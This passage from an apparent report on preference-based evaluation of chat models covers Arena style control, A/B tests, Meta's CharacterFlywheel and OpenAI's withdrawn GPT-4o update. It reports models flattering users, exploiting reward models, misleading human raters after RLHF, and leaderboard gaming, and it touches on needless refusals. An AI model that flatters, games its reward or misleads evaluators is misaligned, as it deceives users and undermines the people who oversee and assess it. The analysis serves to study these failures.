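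Tone seems to matter much more in a simple count of votes, which doesn't adjust for the length of the answers or the models that wrote them. In that count, very positive answers beat neutral ones 63.7% of the time and negative ones 78.3% of the time. Adding length and formatting to the regression reduced the weight of a very positive tone from 0.0419 to 0.0285.

Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because some users ask to be insulted, with requests such as "Roast me".

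With the new controls, Claude 3.7 rose in the ranking, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta had customised this version of Llama to optimise for human preference and should have made that clearer. The model's fall in the ranking doesn't show how much of that customisation was superficial.

### Showdown and loading time

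Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes in the company's own chat app. Users talk to a model of their choice, and the app occasionally has them compare that model's next answer with another model's, without showing which is which.

Longer answers won more often. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. Showdown corrects for differences in token count, formatting and loading time, and for any advantage held by the model the user was already talking to. The table shows how each style control changed the ranks in September 2025.

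| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers, and their scores fell the most after controlling for length. OpenAI's o3 scored higher after controlling for formatting because it often wrote plain text without the codes that the app would have displayed as headings and lists.

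Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought. That would fit the finding in *Worth the Wait?* that voters disliked text that appeared all at once. But slower models may also give better answers.

### Arena's current default

Arena's text ranking used style control by default as of 28 October 2026, according to the model-tracking site LLM Reference. For its search ranking, Arena made ordinary Bradley–Terry, without style control, the default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

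Arena uses the same technique for biases that have nothing to do with style. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles between two models. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias. These corrections are easier to defend than those for length and formatting, because neither an answer's position nor the maker of the earlier replies is part of the answer's quality.

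### When length carries useful detail

In the invented example, suppose the refined model's longer answers won because they included a step that the baseline had left out. The adjusted win rate would still be 56%, even though the model had become more helpful. If the extra text was padding, the adjusted win rate would be fairer than the raw one. The votes would be identical in both cases, so the regression cannot distinguish between them.

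LMSYS gives the example of an answer that reasons step by step, which makes it longer and may also make it more likely to be correct. Correcting for length would then remove some of the credit for being correct.

Correcting for loading time raises the same problem. In Showdown, the "thinking" versions of Claude, which reason before they answer, did better than the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, but they are also slower. The correction lowered their ranking and may have removed some of the benefit of reasoning from their scores.

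Tone can also be related to accuracy. The post on sentiment on LMArena's old blog gives a sample answer for each tone. The "very negative" sample correctly tells a user that Egypt never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge and calls the question nonsense. The "negative" sample gets a riddle wrong, saying a girl has seven sisters instead of one. If negative answers were wrong more often, correcting scores for tone would partly remove the penalty for their mistakes.

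Dubois and colleagues call length a mediator, meaning that it differs between models and in turn affects the votes. Their correction estimates the part of a model's advantage that is not due to length. It assumes that users would want to compare answers of equal length, which Dubois and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

### Features outside the formula

The correction adjusts only for the features in its formula. Anything else that wins votes, such as confident wording or agreement with the user, still counts towards the model's strength. PRISM-X linked sycophancy to higher ratings, for example, but none of the corrections described here has a term for it, and positive tone is at best a rough substitute.

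Some features are also hard to measure. In a personal blog post, Liu (2026) analysed about 98,000 Arena votes using 11 features, including scores for sycophancy and hedging. The sycophancy score had no detectable effect (p = 0.72). This conflicts with PRISM-X, possibly because Liu's score was a basic text feature, while Kirk and colleagues had a language model grade each response. The people and conversations also differed.

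Together, Liu's features ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu acknowledges that the features explain only a small part of the votes. The rest reflects unmeasured style and disagreement between voters as well as quality.

### One weight for many models

Arena and Showdown each estimate one set of weights for length and formatting from votes on all their models. The length weight may not suit a developer's comparison of a refined model with an otherwise identical unrefined one, because length may affect votes differently for that pair.

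Liu's analysis shows how large the difference could be. In battles between models with similar overall win rates, the weight of word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. Suppose the refined model wins 60% of comparisons and its answers are one unit longer. The log-odds of 60% are 0.405, so the adjusted win rate is

1 / (1 + exp(−(0.405 − 0.58))) ≈ 46%

with the larger weight, and

1 / (1 + exp(−(0.405 − 0.14))) ≈ 57%

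with the smaller one. The same votes could therefore indicate a loss or a gain.

This example probably exaggerates the problem for Arena's correction. Liu's main regression used only style features, with no terms for the models themselves. When a strong model faces a weak one and also writes more, such a regression can attribute some of the model's strength to word count and give word count too much weight. Arena's regression includes a strength term for each model, so this bias should be smaller. Even so, Arena's decision about its search ranking shows that style effects change with the setting.

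AlpacaEval estimates a separate length weight for each model instead of borrowing one from other models. Each weight therefore depends on far fewer comparisons, and the estimate can be badly wrong if good and bad answers also differ in length. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate without a safeguard was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length and predicted many wins at equal length.

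The safeguard keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a larger value, so the regression first attributes poor results to the model's strength. This lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. An ordinary developer has no reason to cut answers short, but the test shows that the correction is unreliable when there are few fair comparisons at equal length.

### Matching lengths and rewriting answers

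A developer can avoid most of these assumptions by comparing only answers of similar length, say within 10% of each other. This requires no formula for the effect of length, but it discards the votes on all other pairs. If only 30 of 200 pairs qualify, the win rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The remaining prompts may also be unusual. For instance, they may mostly ask for short facts.

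Another option, which uses every vote, is to calculate one win rate for the prompts where the model's answer is longer and another for those where it is shorter, then average the two. In the invented example, 64% and 48% average to 56%, almost exactly the regression's result. Dubois and colleagues also tested this length-balanced win rate and found that its correlation with Arena's ranking was 0.95, compared with 0.98 for the regression. It was also much easier to manipulate. Cutting GPT-4's weak answers short raised it by 40.8 points, while the regression with its safeguard rose by 8.5.

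The developer could also tell the models to write answers of a set length, as Zhao and colleagues did when they asked a model for a fixed number of paragraphs. The answers then match in length on every prompt, but they are no longer the answers that users would normally get.

Controlled rewrites are a more direct test of style. An editor gives each of the baseline's answers the length and layout of the refined model's, without adding information. Judges then compare three versions of each answer. Suppose they vote as follows:

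| Comparison | Win rate of the first | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Restyled baseline and original baseline | 57% | 0.28 |
| Refined model and restyled baseline | 53% | 0.12 |
| Refined model and original baseline | 60% | 0.41 |

The first two log-odds add up to 0.40, almost the same as the third. So restyling alone would account for about 70% of the refined model's advantage, and the other 30% would come from content and any style the editor failed to copy.

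This design gives better evidence about cause and effect because it changes the style on purpose instead of relying on naturally occurring differences. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting for the same reason.

Rewriting also has weaknesses. An editor can rarely lengthen an answer without adding either information or padding, and padding may put judges off, as it did in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment. Someone also has to check each rewrite for changed facts. Confirming a small remaining advantage takes many votes, about 2,200 to tell a 53% win rate from 50% with 80% power. It makes sense for most developers to use regression on all the votes and controlled rewrites on a sample.

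### Whether style belongs in the score

One argument for correcting scores for style is that style is easy to change. Dubois and colleagues point out that users generally read a score as a measure of the model, not of its instructions. If asking for more detail can raise GPT-4-Turbo's win rate by 14 points, the raw score partly measures a setting that any user could change. Visibly rewarding length also encourages developers to train models for it. Dubois and colleagues found that the models that fell furthest in the rankings after their correction were open models that had gone through preference training, as one would expect if developers had exploited the bias.

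In close Arena battles, style features ranked a win above a loss 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This only weakly supports Liu's description of the top of the ranking as a "beauty pageant", where formatting decides between equally capable models.

The argument for counting style in the score is that it affects how easily people can read and use an answer. A heading, for example, can help someone find the step they need. LMSYS accepts that style is part of what people prefer, and presents style control as a way to see style and content separately. A company deciding which of two versions to release also needs to know how people respond to the answers with their actual length and layout.

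Choosing between raw and adjusted win rates is especially hard for response refinement, because the developer changes style deliberately. Correcting for every feature the rewriting was meant to improve would remove much of the effect being studied. The raw win rate is therefore the right measure of whether people prefer the refined model. To claim that the refined model also has better content, evaluators need the adjusted win rate as well.

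## Live tests with users

A win rate, raw or adjusted, measures how often people prefer one model's answer to another's when they see both side by side. In ordinary use, people see one answer to their own question, then rely on it, ask again or close the app. An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or new model and measures this behaviour over several days.

### What random assignment adds

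Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the model or from chance. If this month's users were compared with last month's, a difference could also come from a school holiday or an advertising campaign that changed who uses the app.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a typical test on RedNote, a Chinese social media app with an AI search tool. The developers assigned users to groups by ID number, so a returning user kept the same model. Each experimental group received 10% of the traffic, and the developers compared its results with those of the SFT model already in use. They report gains on all their main measures of engagement and think users had to reword searches less often.

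A/B tests usually need far more people than side-by-side votes. Each person sees only one version, so differences between people add noise that a direct comparison avoids. Suppose 30% of the old model's users return a week later, compared with 31% of the new model's. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 33,000 users in each group.

The two methods can also disagree because users adapt their requests to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which 100 users of each model ask for a routine work email. Users who get an unusable draft leave. Those who get a usable but generic draft ask for another routine email, and those who get an excellent draft ask for a difficult one, such as one raising concerns about the team's direction. Any usable draft counts as a success.

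| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine emails | 90% | 90% |
| Success on difficult emails | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests, routine and difficult | 80 and 10 | 10 and 80 |
| Success on second requests | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Average over both rounds | 86.7% | 81.1% |

Model B is at least as good at both tasks, but it scores lower in the A/B test because its excellent first drafts encourage people to ask for harder things. Model B would have succeeded on 87.8% of the second requests that users made to model A. A model can also raise its average by steering people towards easy requests. Li therefore recommends reporting what users asked for and how well each model did on each type of task.

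Users may try a new model more often because it is new, so developers sometimes discard the first days of a test. Li points out that discarding them gives more weight to later days, when the two groups' requests may have drifted further apart. A test can also miss an improvement on a task if users have learned from the old model not to attempt it.

### Liking, clicking, continuing and returning

A live test can record several signals, and they do not measure the same thing.

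| Signal | What the developer observes | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated liking | A rating or choice that the user gives on request | The user's behaviour may not match it |
| Thumbs-up | A click on one response | The user may be thanking the model at the end of a chat |
| Continued conversation | Another message soon after the response | The user may still lack an answer |
| Retention | A return visit on a later day | The user may return from habit or dependence |

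In PRISM-X, the model people said they liked best differed from the one they spoke to first or wrote to most often.

The product's purpose also changes how a developer should read a signal. In RedNote's search tool, fewer reworded queries suggest that the first answer was good enough. In a chat app built for entertainment, another message is usually what the developer wants.

### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

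Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta used live tests to improve AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight afterwards. Each cycle had eight steps:

1. **Filter the traffic.** Software removes unsafe conversations and information that could identify people.
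2. **Sample it.** A program drops prompts with nearly the same meaning. Meta then adjusts the mix so that at least 10% of samples are first turns and no character accounts for more than 3% of conversations.
3. **Annotate responses.** Trained annotators rank pairs by how engaging they are, mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor responses.
4. **Filter the pairs.** Meta filters pairs by their differences in length and number of emoji, so that the reward model does not learn to rely on these features.
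5. **Train reward models.** Bradley–Terry models learn from the annotators' choices, and smaller models predict user signals such as a thumbs-up.
6. **Select training responses.** Meta uses best-of-n sampling, also called rejection sampling, on recent prompts and keeps a winner only if its score passes a threshold.
7. **Fine-tune the chat model.** SFT comes first, followed by a small round of DPO, mainly for urgent safety and style fixes, and then reinforcement learning (RL).
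8. **Test the result.** After offline tests, Meta runs a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

The reward models needed frequent retraining. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of pairs from its latest batch of existing conversations, but on only 56% to 58% of pairs from the next three batches. Recent prompts also helped in RL. In an A/B test of two models with the same starting point, the one trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth than the one trained on older prompts.

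Breadth and depth are Meta's two measures of engagement:

breadth = average share of days on which a user was active

depth = total activity / number of users with any activity

Meta reports the relative change in each. If users were active on 20% of days with the old model and 21.8% with the new one, Meta would report a 9% rise in breadth.

Depth counts only people who used the product during the test, so it can rise when light users leave. Suppose 50 people send 2 messages each and 50 send 20 each, for an average of 11. If 20 of the light users stop and nothing else changes, depth rises by 20% to 13.25, although total messages fall. Breadth would also fall, so a developer needs to look at both measures.

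### Results of the seven-day tests

The table shows how engagement with each version after the launch compared with the model then in use, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.38% (−1.7 to 1.0) | +3.5% (−0.8 to 8.0) |
| V9 | +1.73% (0.7 to 2.8) | +1.4% (−3.0 to 6.0) |
| V10 | +2.09% (0.9 to 3.3) | +3.8% (0.4 to 7.3) |
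| V11 | +4.47% (3.5 to 5.5) | +18.2% (15.8 to 20.7) |
| V12 | +0.05% (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9% (−5.6 to −0.2) |
| V13 | +2.12% (1.6 to 2.7) | +19.4% (17.2 to 21.7) |
| V14 | +8.8% (6.5 to 11.2) | +11.2% (7.4 to 15.2) |
| V15 | +0.41% (−0.1 to 0.9) | +5.0% (4.0 to 6.0) |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight models improved both measures, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Their figures show that only six did, because V8 fell slightly in breadth and V12 fell in depth. Four of those six had intervals entirely above zero on both measures.

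Image generation contributed to the gains along with better text. V9 let users request images, and Meta credits this feature with a 1.7% gain in breadth, essentially all of that version's increase. V10 could also create images without a request, which Nie and colleagues call the main driver of engagement in that version.

Longer responses do not explain the gains either. The average response shrank from 67.8 tokens in V8 to 40.6 in V14, the version with the largest gain in breadth. People chatting with a fictional character may prefer short replies, so this doesn't contradict the length effects that other researchers found in ordinary assistants.

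Nie and colleagues also report that scores on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, rose from 59.2% for V2 to 84.8% for V7. The whole increase came before the public launch, so the later live tests cannot have caused it. The Llama 70B model that Meta used as a baseline scored 87.5%.

After the launch, between V8 and V14, scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 81.1% to 86.7%, but scores on MBPP, a programming test, fell from 70.0% to 55.8%. The A/B tests would not have revealed the decline in programming, though it may matter little to people chatting with characters.

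### The version that failed

On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored V12's responses higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, the highest figure for any version. But engagement depth among real users fell by 2.9%.

Nie and colleagues conclude that RL had pushed V12 towards responses that the reward model overrated. A second win rate had pointed to the problem before the live test, as V12 scored only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. Meta now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and aims to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%.

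The evidence for the 65% limit is weak. V11 and V14 were among the most successful versions, yet both exceeded it on user traffic, with 66.5% and 68.1%. Nie and colleagues say that the versions after V12 stayed within the limit, but V14 did not. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes V12 more clearly, since it was 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other version.

Meta also found that training had amplified some surface features. "OMG" appeared in 4.14% of responses and "LOL" in 3.3%. Removing repeated phrases from training responses and RL prompts reduced their use in live traffic by 60%.

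Emoji were harder to control. In one experiment, Meta removed all emoji from responses before the reward model scored them, so that emoji could not raise the score. The average number of emoji per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of RL. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, so Meta now cleans the prompts too.

They also link V12's failure to heavy emoji use, which they say rose sharply in V11 and V12. But in their appendix, the share of responses with emoji is lower in V11 (15.9%) and V12 (16.7%) than in V10 (20.2%).

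### Why Meta kept only two user signals

Meta trained models to predict five user reactions: another message within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. It kept only the predictions of another message and of a thumbs-up, because these gave consistent results. Both also largely agreed with the reward model trained on annotators' choices.

Even these two signals only help to rank candidates in rejection sampling. Nie and colleagues consider them unsafe as direct targets for RL, for four reasons:

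- **Delay.** Users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but click on the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over useful questions.
- **Endings.** Users tend to click at the end of a conversation, when flattery and friendly goodbyes are common. The predictor may therefore reward flattery.
- **Type of activity.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and image requests. The predictor can score the activity instead of the response.
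- **Earlier turns.** The predictor pays too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed.

Rejection sampling limits the damage because the signals can only change which existing candidate Meta selects, while RL can keep changing the model's responses until they exploit a flaw in the predictor.

All these results come from Meta's tests of its own product. Nie and colleagues do not say exactly which actions count as engagement, so outsiders cannot fully interpret the gains. Seven days is also too short to show whether users later tire of a character.

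More engagement doesn't necessarily mean that users are better off. A person may send more messages because they enjoy talking to a character, or because they find it hard to stop when they should be asleep. Nie and colleagues report no measure of users' wellbeing that could distinguish these cases.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days, even though it had done well in an A/B test. The company explained why in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

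OpenAI trains its chat models with SFT and then RL. The RL stage combines reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the effects worse.

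Adding a new signal can change which response is chosen. Suppose an honest response scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest response ranks higher on the main signal alone, but the flattering one can rank higher when the two scores are combined.

| Weight on main signal and thumbs | Honest response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
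| 80% and 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% and 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

With the second set of weights, RL would make flattery more likely even though the main signal still favours honesty.

Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's general behaviour:

- **Offline evaluations** generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.
- **A/B tests** suggested that the small number of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI normally looks at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in such tests.
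- **Expert testers** had mixed views. Some said that the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style.

OpenAI released the model because of positive signals from users. But users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had been used in training and were also a standard measure in its A/B tests, so a model that learned to earn thumbs-ups through flattery would score better on that measure. The same problem arises when one language model serves as the judge in both training and evaluation.

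The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Press reports give a somewhat different account of the warnings from OpenAI's post, which says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, engineers compared several candidates. Four employees said that users preferred one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's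 tone found HH too sycophantic and advised against releasing it.

The employees' account also raises a doubt about one of OpenAI's proposed remedies. In its first post, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If users returned to HH more often, daily return rates would also have favoured the sycophantic model, so OpenAI would need a measure of satisfaction that does more than count visits.

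OpenAI announced several changes to its release process:

- It would treat problems with behaviour, including personality, reliability and deception, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the checks before each release.
- It would give more weight to experts who spend time talking to the model.
- It would let some volunteers try certain models early and give direct feedback.
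- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

With these changes, expert judgement and specific tests can override a favourable average. Experts may still miss the next problem, and OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations will not catch everything.

Fortune (2026) reported that some users protested OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, partly because they found its successor colder. OpenAI said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune estimated at about 100,000 people. Even strong preferences in such a small group would barely change an average over all users.

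### Learning from feedback inside conversations

Users also give feedback in words, for example by writing "that's too long" or asking the same question again. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, turned such comments into training data using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT:

1. GPT-4 looks for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as thanks, praise, corrections and requests for a revision.
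2. It summarises what the user wanted, for example a shorter and more direct answer.
3. The response that drew a complaint becomes the rejected response.
4. GPT-4 writes the chosen response, with the summary as its instructions and a reminder to be safe.

This produced 20,281 preference pairs. In another version of the data, the model being trained wrote both responses. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three small chat models on the chosen responses and then used DPO on the pairs. As a control, they trained the same models on prompts from UltraFeedback, for which GPT-4 wrote two responses and picked the better one without user feedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for the models trained on GPT-4's responses.

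| Model | Before training | UltraFeedback prompts | WildFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 32.5% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3 | 22.9% | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 40.6% | 39.4% |

The control accounts for most of the improvement, so these models gained mainly from training on GPT-4's responses. Phi 3 and Llama 3 did about two points better with user feedback than in the control, and Qwen 2 did slightly worse. The two datasets had different prompts, so the two-point gains may not come from the feedback.

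Shi and colleagues also tested the models on conversations from users whose data they had not used for training. GPT-4 preferred the WildFeedback version of Llama 3 to the UltraFeedback version in 45.5% of comparisons and the reverse in 38.8%. When GPT-4 also saw a checklist of what the user had wanted, it preferred the WildFeedback version in 50.8%. But GPT-4 had written both the checklist and the chosen training responses, and the original users never saw the new answers. A live test would show whether users complain less.

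Explicit feedback in conversations is also mostly negative. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. A developer who relies only on explicit feedback will therefore learn little about which responses worked.

Praise can be misleading too: Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that users sometimes praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused. They also found that using the content of complaints to improve training responses helped on the short questions in MT-Bench but not on the longer, more complex tasks in WildBench.

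Users may also complain when a model correctly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on about 186,000 examples of feedback and used a language model to find these unjustified complaints, which corrected only about 572 labels. The correction raised the smaller reward model's accuracy in preferring a correct refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%, but lowered its accuracy in preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request from 97.0% to 72.0%.

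## When preference rises and quality does not

OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025. Users who tried the update had liked it, although it flattered them. A preference score can rise without a real improvement because raters miss errors, because the style they like makes a model less accurate, or because developers tune a model to one leaderboard. An attempt to remove one bias can also strengthen another.

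### Errors that raters miss

In 2023, many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's responses, hoping to match its quality cheaply. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) and found that the models learned ChatGPT's style without the knowledge behind it. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests with known answers, the models closed little or none of the gap between their base model and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily.

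Response refinement carries the same risk when a large model does the rewriting. If the large model adds details beyond the smaller model's knowledge, the smaller model may learn to supply such details whether or not they are correct. The doubtful advice in the refined answer about table care would fit this explanation, but a single answer is weak evidence.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training on human preferences, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes errors harder to spot. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming problems.

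Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation and so competes with Arena, later reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, a voter chose an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer correctly pointed out that the sizes differ. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

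The two errors that Surge describes are clear, but the 52% figure is harder to interpret. Surge counts every disagreement as a wrong vote, although people can reasonably prefer different answers to many prompts. Chiang and colleagues' experts disagreed with Arena users only 17% to 27% of the time, but those experts judged battles between a strong model and a weaker one, where agreement is easier. Surge asserts that voters skim for two seconds but offers no measurement.

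### Warmth that costs accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what happens when a developer rewrites training responses to sound warmer. Their method closely resembles response refinement:

1. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 responses.
2. GPT-4o rewrote each response with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. Its instructions were to preserve the meaning and the facts exactly.
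3. They fine-tuned five chat models on the result: two Llama models, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o.
4. They compared each warm model with its original on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

Warm models made more errors on all four sets of questions, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The average increase on plain questions was 7.43 points, below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's summary. The increase was larger when the user sounded sad or stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

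| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 |
| Any of three emotions | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several regressions, one of which puts the gap on plain questions at 6.8 points.

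Ibrahim and colleagues then checked other explanations. The warm models' answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. But adjusting for length only lowered the effect from 7.43 points to 6.99. Scores on MMLU and school mathematics barely changed, except that the smaller Llama model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who checked only these two benchmarks would have missed most of the damage.

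In the most informative check, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same conversations again in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style, which they called cold. Three models fine-tuned on the cold responses did about as well as their originals or better, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the errors. The researchers acknowledge, however, that the warm and cold responses may differ in more than warmth.

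The experiment also shows the limits of telling a rewriter to keep the facts, an instruction that An and colleagues' prompt lacked. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 rewrites with the originals. Even if all 50 were accurate, up to about 6% of the rest could contain errors, so some of the damage may come from errors in the training text. But training can also change a model's answers on subjects the training text doesn't cover. Warm human writing often avoids contradiction, so a model that learns to write warmly may also learn to avoid contradicting people.

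Ibrahim and colleagues confirmed that people found the warm models warmer, but their accuracy tests did not measure which models people preferred. The case for a trade-off between preference and accuracy therefore needs other evidence that people prefer warmer models. PRISM-X provides some, as it found that friend-like behaviour was associated with slightly higher ratings. A stronger test would collect preference votes and check facts on the same answers.

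### Advice that people like too much

Factual tests miss another kind of agreement, in which a model approves of what someone did without stating anything false. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is by giving 11 chat models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

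Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how the sycophantic replies changed average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

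| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral wording | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Chat about a real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic models more, and were about 13% more willing to use them again. They often described these models as "objective" or "fair". In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

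The experiments had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The effects are therefore differences between endorsement and criticism, and criticism may account for part of them. No crowd had judged the real conflicts, so some of the participants in them may have been right. The main outcomes were judgements and intentions reported immediately after one interaction, so they do not show what people did later.

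The experiments varied the replies people received, not the training method. They therefore support a narrower conclusion than *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a response in *Science* that takes the findings to establish a causal link between how developers align models and how people behave. The evidence on training comes from PRISM-X, where models fine-tuned on people's preferences became more sycophantic. Together, the experiments and PRISM-X suggest how training on votes could make advice worse while its ratings improve.

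### Tuning to the leaderboard

A developer can raise its public ranking by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena let some companies do this privately. They identified 27 unreleased Meta models on the site in the month before Llama 4 launched and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also enters models on Arena, and they acknowledge this interest in the paper.

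As with checkpoints, the highest of many scores is partly luck, so it tends to be too high even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose the random errors in the scores are independent and follow a bell curve. Then the expected error of the highest of n scores, in standard errors, is

∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. The logic is the same as for best-of-n sampling: one score equals z, and the other n − 1 all fall below it.

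| Number of equally good variants | Expected error of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 27 | 2.00 |

With 1,000 votes per variant, the standard error is about 11 rating points. The top-rated of 27 identical models would therefore be overrated by about 22 points, enough to predict a 53% win rate against an equally good model.

Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. The 17-point difference is only about 1.1 times its standard error, so it is ordinary chance, but it was enough for four other models to rank between the copies. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors.

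The paper's simulated gains are less clear. Its main text reports about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while its summary of the same simulation reports about 100 points from testing 10. With 20 variants and 1,000 votes each, chance alone would give about 21 points. The simulated variants also differed in true strength, so some of the gain came from finding a variant that voters actually preferred.

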